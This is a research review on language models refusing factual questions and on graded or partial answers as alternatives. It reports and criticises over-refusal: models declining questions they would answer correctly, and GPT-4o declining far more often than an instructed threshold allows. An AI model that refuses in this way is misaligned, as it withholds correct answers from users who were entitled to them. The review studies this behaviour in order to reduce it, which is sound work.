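# Graded confidence and partial answers as alternatives to refusal in language models

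## What is lost when a model may only answer or refuse?

A large language model can answer many factual questions using only the parameters it learned in training, without consulting a search engine or document. Researchers usually study this ability with short questions that have one checkable answer, and the difficult ones concern rare facts. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. A model that never learned the answer will often name a station anyway, in the same tone it uses for the capital of France. Such false statements are usually called hallucinations.

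One way to reduce errors is to train the model to decline when it is unsure. This is called abstention or refusal (refusals of dangerous requests are a separate subject). A model that declines every question makes no errors, so researchers report both the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share it answers correctly among those it attempts. Over-refusal means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly. The better a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the less over-refusal comes with a given reduction in errors.

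### How refusal tuning works

The standard way to train a model to refuse questions is refusal-aware instruction tuning. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The trainer starts with an existing model and a set of questions with known answers. The model answers each question ten times, with random sampling so that the answers can differ, and the trainer calculates the share, μ, that match the reference answer. If μ is at least a chosen threshold, τ, the training example keeps its original answer; otherwise, the trainer replaces that answer with "I don't know". Finetuning the original model on these examples teaches it to refuse the kinds of questions it used to get wrong. R-Tuning, an earlier version, uses one answer per question instead of ten.

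The recipe itself causes some over-refusal. If τ is 0.5, a question that the model gets right four times in ten becomes an "I don't know", and the four right answers are lost along with the six wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested refusal tuning on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, using TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. The original model answered 54.0% of the questions correctly and 46.0% incorrectly. After plain refusal tuning, it answered 41.3% correctly and 18.3% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Errors fell by more than half, but correct answers also fell by nearly a quarter. Refusal does not account for all of the drop in correct answers, because finetuning on unaltered answers also lowered their share, to 48.6%.

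Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. In a static conflict, two questions have nearly the same internal representation in the model, but one is labelled with an answer and the other with "I don't know". A dynamic conflict arises because finetuning changes what the model can answer, while the labels still reflect what it could answer at the start. Their method, CRaFT, drops refusal examples on which the model is already improving. It then favours ordinary examples that the model answers with high certainty and refusal examples that it answers with low certainty.

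With CRaFT, LLaMA2-7B-Chat got 12.9% of TriviaQA questions wrong, a clear gain, but it got only 38.5% right, fewer than with plain refusal tuning. CRaFT still scores higher on the summary measure that Zhu and colleagues propose, 23.3 against 19.7. This score is the share right minus the share wrong multiplied by the untuned model's ratio of right to wrong answers (here about 1.17). Whether CRaFT is an improvement therefore depends on how heavily one penalizes errors. The models are old and the exact figures are out of date, but such results are still difficult to interpret. Yona and colleagues complain that many claimed reductions in hallucination only move a model along an existing trade-off, by making it refuse more.

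Developers can now easily adjust how a model trades off answering against refusing. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained models to begin each response with a marker for refusing or responding, so that a developer can set the refusal rate after training with a threshold on the marker's probability. It is harder to get a score for which even one threshold works well.

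### Calibration and discrimination

The calibration and discrimination of a confidence score both matter here. Calibration is how closely the score matches how often answers are correct. With a perfectly calibrated score, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, one sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

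ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Zero is perfect.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it, even though doing so ruins the calibration of a well-calibrated model.

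A score can also be perfectly calibrated and useless for refusal. Yona and colleagues give the case of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Set it beside a second, equally invented model with the same accuracy, over 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.6 on all 1,000 answers | 0.9 on 500 answers, 0.3 on the other 500 |
| Right answers | 600 | 450 in the 0.9 group, 150 in the 0.3 group |
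| Wrong answers | 400 | 50 in the 0.9 group, 350 in the 0.3 group |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC (ties count half) | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Right answers left if a threshold must hold errors to 50 | 0 | 450 |

Both models have an ECE of zero. With model A, a threshold can only keep every answer, including 400 errors, or refuse every answer, including 600 right ones. With model B, refusing the low group removes 350 of the 400 errors but also 150 right answers, a quarter of the 600. Even with model B, the score doesn't distinguish the right answers in the low group from the wrong ones.

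Something close to model A occurs in practice. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which tests confidence methods on reasoning and agent tasks, warns that some calibrators reach an ECE near zero merely by flattening the scores. One of the paper's own methods, applied to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, has an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.757 in one set of tests. Its calibration is excellent but its discrimination is middling, so a developer who looked only at the ECE would expect far too much from a refusal threshold.

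### The simulated cost of refusal

Yona and colleagues measured this loss with a simulation that involves no language model. They generated 25,000 synthetic answers, 75% correct and 25% wrong, and drew a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each. Scores for correct answers came from a Beta(1.8, 1.0) distribution, which leans towards the top of that range, and scores for wrong answers came from Beta(1.0, 1.3), which leans towards the bottom. They made the two distributions overlap a great deal to reproduce the confidence profile that Nakkiran and colleagues had published for real models in 2025. They then applied isotonic regression, which rescales scores without reversing their order. This left the scores almost perfectly calibrated, so any remaining loss comes from the overlap rather than from poor calibration. The resulting scores have an AUROC of 0.71.

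They then raised a refusal threshold from 0 to 1 and recorded, at each point, the percentages of all questions answered correctly and wrongly. Cutting wrong answers from 25% to 5% of questions also eliminated 52% of the correct answers.

The two curves provide a check on the size of this loss. The share of wrong answers that score above a threshold t is (1 − t)^1.3. For errors to fall from 25% to 5%, that share must be one fifth, which puts t at about 0.71. The share of correct answers that score below t is then t^1.8, or about 54%. The small difference from the reported 52% is expected because that figure comes from sampled and rescaled data.

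Better discrimination makes refusal cheaper. At an AUROC of 0.85, Yona and colleagues report a loss of about 28% of the correct answers for the same target, and the loss falls below 5% only from an AUROC of 0.95 upwards. Per 100 questions, arithmetic gives the following:

| AUROC | Correct answers lost | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no refusals) | none | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 59 |
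| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| 0.95 | under 5% | over 71 | 5 | under 24 |

In the 0.71 row, the model refused 59 questions, and the answer it withheld was right for 39 of them. A user told "I don't know" would have been better served by the answer about two-thirds of the time.

The target is also less strict than it sounds, because "error rate" here means wrong answers as a share of all questions, including refused ones. Of the 41 answers the model still gives at an AUROC of 0.71, 5 are wrong, which is 12%. If only 5% of the answers given could be wrong, the same two formulas would put the threshold at roughly 0.985, and the model would withhold about 97% of its correct answers. That last figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curves near 1, where a real model may well do better, so it is best read as a warning that the definition of error rate matters.

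AUROC alone does not determine how many correct answers are lost to refusal. The loss also depends on the initial error rate and the shapes of the two distributions. Model B above, with an AUROC of only 0.81 and an initial error rate of 40%, reached the 5% target with a loss of 25%, less than the simulated loss at 0.85. Its errors were concentrated in one group. Yona and colleagues document the distributions only for the 0.71 case, so readers cannot check how much the 28% and 5% figures depend on the distributions used. They advise against relying on AUROC alone and ask researchers to plot the full curve of correct answers kept against errors allowed.

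Yona and colleagues plot results on SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 test of short factual questions, and find that most frontier models rarely refuse and make many errors. The models with fewer errors achieve this by refusing often, and they lose correct answers as a result. No model in the plot answers a large share of the questions while making few errors.

### How good is discrimination in practice?

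How much is lost by refusing depends on where real models fall between 0.71 and 0.95. Yona and colleagues reviewed published values and found them clustered between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. They name three sources. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Its method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Savage and colleagues (2025) found a best value of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions. Kang and colleagues (2025) got 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies, the case closest to rare facts. Three sources are few for a review, and the models were already old when it appeared. Yona and colleagues add that 0.95 is far above anything reported for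 knowledge-intensive tasks, but later papers cast some doubt on this claim.

The broadest later comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), stays within the range. It ran 16 detection methods under one protocol on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, the best method for each model averaged between 0.78 and 0.82. Confidence that the model states in its own output did much worse, between 0.62 and 0.68. Training helps somewhat, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports about 0.75 after finetuning for this purpose. For newer and larger systems, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Confidence Comes from Experience* reports values mostly between 0.73 and 0.86, with one at 0.90, though its tasks are not mainly recall.

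Several papers report AUROCs above 0.90, but much of this is due to the dataset. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) applies one method to one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and obtains 0.97 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of open-domain questions. An AUROC therefore means little without its dataset. In *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), the proposed method reaches 0.92 to 0.94 on one question set, but perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable the answer's words are under the model, already scores 0.88 to 0.90 on the same set.

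The highest consistent figures come from probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports 0.94 to 0.96 for simple probes on three datasets, using each model's best layer. If values like these held for a model answering freely, very little would be lost through refusal. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that four of the six test collections they examined place both the correct and the false answer in the model's prompt. On one of these, a crude comparison of the two texts scored 0.98 without any access to the model. A probe that scores highly on such data may therefore be detecting only differences in wording, not the model's uncertainty. On HaluBench, where the model responds freely, the best supervised probes still scored about 0.91, while methods trained without labels marking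 answers as right or wrong stayed near chance.

Even a sound probe may not work well outside the topics it was trained on. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tested probes for biographical facts on Gemma-3-12B and found AUROCs of roughly 0.64 to 0.76 on material like the training data. On other topics, the averages dropped to between 0.55 and 0.60, which is little better than guessing.

The best evidence against the pessimistic reading is a small study of recent models. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models to give a confidence with each answer to TriviaQA questions. Without any training, these confidences reached an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. But the study kept only 99 questions, on which the two models made nine and eight errors, so a few different answers could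 change these values considerably. Yona and colleagues also class TriviaQA as a test of well-known facts, on which they expect hallucination to look milder than on rare ones. Repeated sampling failed to expose four of DeepSeek's nine errors, because three further samples all gave the same wrong answer.

However, Meyer and colleagues found that automatic scoring had marked several correct answers as wrong, for instance because the reference had "Hazell" and the model gave "James Hazell". Checking every apparent error by hand raised the measured accuracy of DeepSeek Flash from 86% to 91%. Such scoring mistakes also lower AUROC, because a correct answer given with high confidence but marked wrong counts as a confident error. They may account for some of the range in the older published figures, but nobody has worked out how much.

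Refusing can lose less when the questions are multiple-choice. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six models that assign a probability to the option they select, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.90. One of them, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, gave 979 of its 1,271 answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 26 of those were wrong. If it had refused whenever the probability was below 0.90, it would have kept 77% of its answers, with fewer than 3% of them wrong. However, such a test lists the right option, so the model only has to recognise it.

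The later evidence is thinner for free recall of obscure facts, the setting Yona and colleagues had in mind. The biography probes score at or below the bottom of the published range. Meyer and colleagues obtained 0.88 on biographical claims from DeepSeek Flash, but their sample contained only five claims that the evidence contradicted. A loss of between a quarter and a half of the correct answers remains a fair working estimate for obscure facts, but it is probably too high for popular trivia.

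## What can a model say instead, and who then decides whether to rely on it?

When a model refuses a question it would have answered correctly, the reader never sees the correct answer. The model can instead give its best answer and state its uncertainty, or give only the part in which it has fairly high confidence.

### Six replies to one question

Suppose someone asks a model in what year a small railway museum opened. Over ten random samples, the model gives 1987 six times, 1989 three times and 1992 once. The museum and the numbers are inventions, but a developer could turn a real set of samples into any of these replies:

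| Reply | What it keeps | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| "1987" | The likeliest year | Any sign that four samples disagreed |
| "I don't know" | A warning that the model is unsure | Every candidate year |
| "1987, about 60%" | The likeliest year and its share of the samples | The other candidates |
| "Probably 1987, possibly 1989" | Two years and their order | How far 1987 is ahead, and the stray 1992 |
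| "The late 1980s" | A range that covers nine of the ten samples | The exact year and the lean towards 1987 |
| "It occupies an old engine shed and owns two steam locomotives. I don't know when it opened." | Other facts and a clearly marked gap | Every candidate year |

If the museum opened in 1989, the plain "1987" is a confident error, a false claim stated without doubt. "1987, about 60%" and "probably 1987, possibly 1989" are graded answers, because they indicate how likely the answer is to be right. The last two replies in the table are partial answers, which give some of what the person asked for and omit or mark the rest. "The late 1980s" is the safest claim about the date, and a reader who only needs the decade loses nothing. Choosing how vague to be requires separate methods.

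The 60% is the share of samples that agree, which measures the model's intrinsic uncertainty. Whether 60% of such answers are true is a separate question of calibration. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If a model answers "1987" 60% of the time in the long run, that answer will appear four to eight times in about nine out of ten sets of ten samples, so the figure could easily have been 50% or 70%.

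Developers already have to choose among these forms. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, recommends everyday wording such as "I think" or "it might be" rather than percentages, unless someone asks for them. It reserves "I don't know" for cases with no leading guess. For uncertain quantities, it recommends round numbers and ranges, so a model asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age should answer "100-150" rather than "127".

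The Model Spec also tells the model to leave out a doubtful detail that the reply doesn't need. In a general description of the museum, the model would leave out the opening date. Here the person asked for the date, so if the model leaves it out, the reply has to say so. Otherwise the reader can't tell whether the date was unknown or overlooked.

### Questions that nobody can answer

All six replies assume that the museum opened. If the town planned it but never built it, even "1987, about 60%" is misleading, because it suggests that the museum opened in another year if not in 1987.

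In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) separate questions that a particular model can't answer from questions that have no definite answer for anyone. Their example of the second kind is which animal sits on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy. The ornament is a fruit, and a good reply corrects the false premise. They also cover questions that lack a necessary detail, are about the future or have several possible meanings.

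To train a model to explain why a question can't be answered, Deng and colleagues wrote only 20 pairs of questions, each with an answerable version and an unanswerable one. The model used these as examples to rewrite 5,568 ordinary questions with known answers as unanswerable ones. It was then given each rewritten question with the original and the type of fault, and wrote a reply explaining why the new question had no answer. Next, it scored how much the new question and reply differed in meaning from the original question and answer. Deng and colleagues filtered the examples by this score because a model that struggles to recognise unanswerable questions can still compare two texts. They finetuned the model on the examples that passed and repeated the process for three rounds.

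Human raters then judged the replies of Vicuna 7B, a small open model from 2023. On questions with a missing detail, the untuned model scored 0.95 for honesty but only 0.10 for helpfulness. After training, the scores were 1.65 and 1.30. The highest score reported for any method was 1.95. Averaged over the four types, helpfulness rose from 0.71 to 1.24, but on ambiguous questions it was still only 0.40.

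The trained model also has to detect the problem with a question before it can explain it. On a public test set, its F1 score for telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones rose from 0.55 to 0.68. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. At 0.68, the model would still sometimes make up an answer to an unanswerable question and sometimes treat an answerable one as unanswerable.

Ambiguity can also produce disagreement like that in the museum example. The museum may have opened to members in 1987 and to the public in 1989. The complete answer would then be "1987 for members, 1989 for the public", and giving a percentage instead would be a mistake. Yona and colleagues therefore argue that a single confidence number isn't enough, and that a model needs to identify the source of its uncertainty so that it can choose between "it depends what you mean" and "I don't recall".

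Under the Model Spec, whether a model answers or asks for clarification depends on how easily it can guess what the user means. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and note that there are other Rochesters. If someone asks for the Giants' roster and nothing in the context identifies the team, the model should ask which one. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

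### Why the reader's stakes matter

For questions that do have an answer, the main argument for graded replies is that readers differ in what an error would cost them. Let b be what a reader gains by acting on a true answer, c what the reader loses by acting on a false one, and p the probability that the answer is true. Doing nothing is worth zero. Acting is then worth, on average,

p·b − (1 − p)·c

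which is positive when p > c / (b + c).

Suppose two people ask about the museum, and the 60% is well calibrated. One is writing a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good, so b = c = 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The quiz-writer should use 1987, for an average gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The other is ordering a bronze plaque, which would have to be recast if the date were wrong, so b = 1, c = 9 and the threshold is 0.9. Using 1987 straight away would give the plaque-buyer an average loss of 3.0.

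The plaque-buyer can still use the answer as a lead. If a visit to the town archive costs 0.5 and settles whether 1987 is right, it is worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 on average. The quiz-writer would do better to skip the visit.

| Reply | Quiz-writer (c = 1) | Plaque-buyer (c = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "1987", taken at face value | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| "1987, about 60%" | +0.2, by using it | +0.1, by checking first |

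The zeros are based on the assumption that neither person would look for the year without a candidate to start from. A model that can only answer or refuse applies the same confidence threshold to both people. If the threshold is below 60%, it gives both of them a bare "1987", and the plaque-buyer may rely on it. If the threshold is above 60%, it refuses both, and the quiz-writer loses a useful answer.

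A quiz-writer who used 100 answers given at 60% confidence would gain 20, while a plaque-buyer who used the same answers would lose 300.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the threshold to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when an automatic classifier should decline to classify a case, given the penalty for declining. Chow's classifier applies the threshold itself, while a model that gives a graded answer leaves that to the reader.

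In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a reader who uses the model's text to forecast how likely each possible answer is, then picks the action with the smallest expected loss under that forecast. In their example, a doctor reads that the model is 60% confident a patient has Condition A, and then chooses a treatment. The researchers object to refusals because a refusal gives the reader neither a plausible claim nor its likelihood.

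Their version also shows why the second most likely answer can matter. Someone looking for a newspaper report of the museum's opening might order the volumes for both 1987 and 1989, since nine of the ten samples gave one of those years. They could choose both volumes from "probably 1987, possibly 1989", but "1987, about 60%" identifies only the first.

### Could the model apply the reader's threshold itself?

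A reader could instead tell the model how bad an error would be and let it decide whether to answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), the reader supplies a threshold τ, and the model scores 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". With τ = 0.9, these scores are the plaque-buyer's stakes divided by ten. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its average score is p − τ, so the model should answer when p is above τ.

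Ordinary models follow such instructions badly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a correct answer and told them the penalty for a wrong one, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least about 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

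Models can also depart from an instructed threshold in the other direction, by declining too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions under an instructed threshold of only 10%. When *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave GPT-4o the option to decline, it declined 56.6% of questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. The paper models this behaviour as an implicit confidence threshold, but a reader who receives a refusal cannot know where that threshold lies.

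Wang and colleagues then took the decision away from the models by asking for a stated confidence with each answer and applying the correct threshold afterwards, much as a careful reader would. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. With scores adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano went from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. This is good evidence for moving the decision outside the model.

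But all those improved scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. The stated confidences were far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, with an expected calibration error of 0.84, so most of its answers were wrong. On questions this difficult, even a reader who followed the stated numbers perfectly would have done better with a model that always refused.

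### What the argument assumes

The argument for grading therefore depends first on the confidence being informative. If only 40% of the answers given with 60% confidence were true, the quiz-writer would lose 0.2 on average by using them. Good calibration prevents this, but the confidence must also be higher for answers that are more likely to be true. If every answer came with the same 60%, the quiz-writer would always use the answer and the plaque-buyer would always visit the archive, and neither could tell which answers deserve more trust.

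*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) raises a different doubt about these numbers. Models answered questions and rated their confidence, then separately chose whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The ratings tracked that choice more closely than whether the answer was right. A stated 60% may therefore be a better guide to whether the model will give 1987 as its answer than to whether the museum opened that year. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding, because confidence can predict which questions a model declines even if higher penalties don't make it decline more of them.

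Some errors do not lower the confidence score. If all ten samples had agreed on a wrong year, every method based on disagreement would have rated that answer nearly certain. Meyer and colleagues saw this in their trivia study. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and accept that only more knowledge will fix them.

The reader also has to understand the confidence a model expresses. Yona and colleagues propose to count only confident errors as hallucinations, so that a suitably hedged false claim becomes a hypothesis for the reader to consider. The claim is still false, however, and is harmless only if the reader treats it as a hypothesis. Band and colleagues therefore define a text's calibration with respect to a particular reader. The same paragraph could lead a doctor to a sound forecast and a patient to a poor one. Experiments are needed to find out how real readers respond.

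The wording of a hedge affects how useful it is to a reader. If "probably" suggests a probability between 50% and 90%, it is precise enough for both the quiz-writer and the plaque-buyer. A reader whose threshold is 70% needs a number, which a model following the Model Spec doesn't give by default.

Finally, the reader must be able to act on the doubt. The quiz-writer can choose another question, and the plaque-buyer can visit the archive. A program that copies the reply into a database field for the year can act on the doubt only if its developer has written a rule for doubtful values.

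### When refusal is still the better reply

Refusal can be safer when readers overlook hedges. A plaque-buyer who overlooks the "about 60%" and orders the plaque loses 3.0 on average, while one who heeds it and checks gains only 0.1. If more than about 3% of plaque-buyers overlook the hedge, the group does better when the model says "I don't know". If the model also serves an equal number of quiz-writers, who gain 0.2 each from the hedged answer, the break-even point rises to about 10% of plaque-buyers.

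When errors are more harmful, it takes even fewer careless readers to cancel the benefit to the others. With c at 99 instead of 9, one plaque-buyer in 400 is enough. Under the Model Spec, a model should accordingly be more cautious when an error could cause serious harm. In one example, which involves a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine, rather than guess that the pills look like ibuprofen or reply only "I can't answer that".

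A hedged guess may also be worse than no answer. OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong one. If a hedged right answer is h better than no answer and a hedged wrong one is k worse, hedging is better than not answering only when the probability p that the guess is right satisfies p > k / (h + k). This threshold is above zero, but it can be low because a hedge should make an error less harmful.

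The Model Spec illustrates this with MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a standard program computes from any text. The hash of "hello" appears on many web pages, so a model may well have memorised it and should give it. The model has almost no chance of guessing the hash of "gremlin", which the program can compute at once. OpenAI therefore prefers that the model say "I'm not sure" and direct the user to the program, rather than offer a guess that begins "I believe". The museum question would be more like the "gremlin" case if the ten samples had produced ten different years.

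## How is a model taught by example to state its confidence?

Without special training, models usually state confidence that is too high, and nearly as high when they are wrong as when they are right. One remedy is supervised finetuning, in which the trainer pairs each question with an answer and a confidence level and trains the model to reproduce both. Refusal tuning works the same way, except that the trainer replaces doubtful answers with "I don't know".

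The hard part of writing the training examples is deciding what confidence each one should state. That confidence has to be measured from the model itself, because people can't judge from their own sense of difficulty what a model will find hard. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than them at arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. The methods below differ mainly in how they measure the model's confidence.

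### Rewording a chatbot's answers

An early system used a separate program to estimate confidence. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) worked with BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot designed for small talk. It answered only 4.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but 29% of its replies sounded confident.

Researchers trained a small network, the calibrator, on 50,000 questions to predict from a chatbot's internal activations whether its answer was right. They also finetuned the chatbot to reword an answer according to a marker for high confidence, low confidence or not knowing. A further marker specified that the answer itself should stay the same. With this marker, 88% of the chatbot's right answers were still right after it reworded them to sound confident, compared with only 57% without it.

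In the finished system, an answer gets confident wording if the calibrator puts its chance of being right above 0.375. Otherwise the chatbot hedges, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard". Human raters judged the replies to 3,793 questions. The counts of right and wrong answers below follow from the reported percentages:

| | Original chatbot | With calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |
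| Share of these that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| Confident and right | about 145 | 28 |
| Confident and wrong | about 917 | 44 |

Confident errors fell by 95%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 5%. The chatbot still gave roughly 190 right answers, about 165 of them hedged. A system that refused below the same threshold would have withheld those 165. However, the hedged answers were right only about 4% of the time, so a reader would have gained very little from them.

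Mielke and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.018 for the calibrator, but assigning 5% confidence to every answer would also give an ECE close to zero. Calibrators given only the question did about as well as the full version, so the calibrators probably learned, in large part, which kinds of questions the chatbot gets wrong.

### Teaching GPT-3 to state a percentage

Lin and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write its own confidence. They used 21 arithmetic tasks, which they divided further by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. For each type of question, they drew 100 examples and labelled every answer with the share that GPT-3 got right. If GPT-3 solved 30% of the questions of one type, every answer of that type was labelled "30%", including the right ones.

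These labels are crude. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. The labels can also penalise a model for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose GPT-3 gets one of two questions of the same type right, so that both are labelled 50%. Ideally, it would state 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one, but training would push both towards 50%. Lin and colleagues therefore stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when the stated confidences were no longer becoming more accurate for individual answers.

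The training questions covered addition, subtraction and similar tasks. One test set used multiplication and division, and another used questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". The answers always came from the original GPT-3, so the tests graded only the confidence.

The table gives two measures as percentages, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on both calibration and discrimination. The calibration error resembles ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

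| Source of the confidence | Several right answers: Brier | Calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage that the finetuned model states | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Probability of the answer's own words | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" after finetuning | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| The same number for every answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

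The stated percentages did best by far on questions with several right answers, although GPT-3 was much more accurate on these than on the training questions. On multiplication and division, their Brier score was no better than that of a constant percentage, and their calibration was clearly worse.

When Lin and colleagues trained the model on multiplication and division instead, its calibration error on questions with several right answers rose from 16.4 to 40.7. Confidence labels above 50% were rare in the new training set, and the finetuned model seemed to state only percentages that appeared there. The training examples therefore need to cover the full range of confidence the model will need later.

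### "I am unsure" against "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to directly comparing hedging with refusing, because it trains the same models both ways. It first sorts each model's training questions by whether the model answered them correctly in a single attempt.

In the "padding" version, every training example keeps the reference answer and adds a question about whether that answer is accurate, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The "replacement" version is ordinary refusal tuning. Where the model had been wrong, it replaces the reference answer with one of 16 expressions such as "It is not known".

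Padding adds the statement of confidence to the reference answer, even when the model's own answer was wrong. Suppose a model answers that a French architect died in Lyon and the reference answer is Paris. The training example then reads "Paris", followed by "I am unsure". Every "I am unsure" in the training data follows a correct answer, so the model learns to express doubt about particular questions but is never trained on a wrong answer marked as doubtful.

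Zhang and colleagues compare the two versions directly only on unanswerable questions, such as why mice can catch cats. Models trained with replacement declined 98% to 100% of these questions, while those trained with padding expressed doubt about 87% to 99%. Replacement scored higher for all three models on all three test sets, and the gap was largest for the smallest model. But such questions favour refusal, because declining them never withholds a correct answer.

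The padding and replacement versions are scored differently on answerable questions. Padding is scored by average precision, which is high when the model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, but doesn't measure how many answers were right. Replacement is scored by its answer rate and its accuracy on the questions it answers. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions answered correctly.

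A variant of padding allows a rough comparison, because Zhang and colleagues report its accuracy. It puts each question to the model ten times and calculates the entropy of the answers,

u = −Σ p_j ln p_j

where p_j is the share of samples that give answer j. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. The museum samples, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, have an entropy of about 0.90. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure", however able the model is, so the label is relative to the other questions.

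The figures below show the share of all questions that LLaMA-13B, a model from 2023, answered correctly. ParaRel tests simple facts, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and "new" means subjects that were absent from training.

| Test | Plain finetuning | Replacement | Padding with sampled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 66.5% | 38.3% | 70.5% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 41.8% | 23.0% | 48.4% |
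| MMLU, familiar subjects | 43.0% | 24.4% | 41.9% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 51.2% | 32.5% | 51.7% |

Replacement lost between 36% and 45% of the correct answers that plain finetuning gave. With the smaller LLaMA-7B on familiar MMLU subjects, the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 4%. Padding gave about as many correct answers as plain finetuning, and sometimes more.

Padding also kept the wrong answers, which were 30% to 58% of the total in these four tests, compared with 6% to 18% for replacement. Whether padding is better depends on how many of its errors carried "I am sure", and Zhang and colleagues don't give that number. The calibration results are encouraging, with an ECE of 0.06 to 0.12 for the sampled variant, compared with 0.20 to 0.26 for a plainly finetuned model that used agreement among its samples as its confidence. But ECE is calculated from numerical scores, and the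 reader would see only "sure" or "unsure".

### Turning self-assessment into phrases

Later methods attach the confidence to the model's own answer, so the training data can include wrong answers labeled with low confidence. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, did this with two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0, each with and without instruction tuning.

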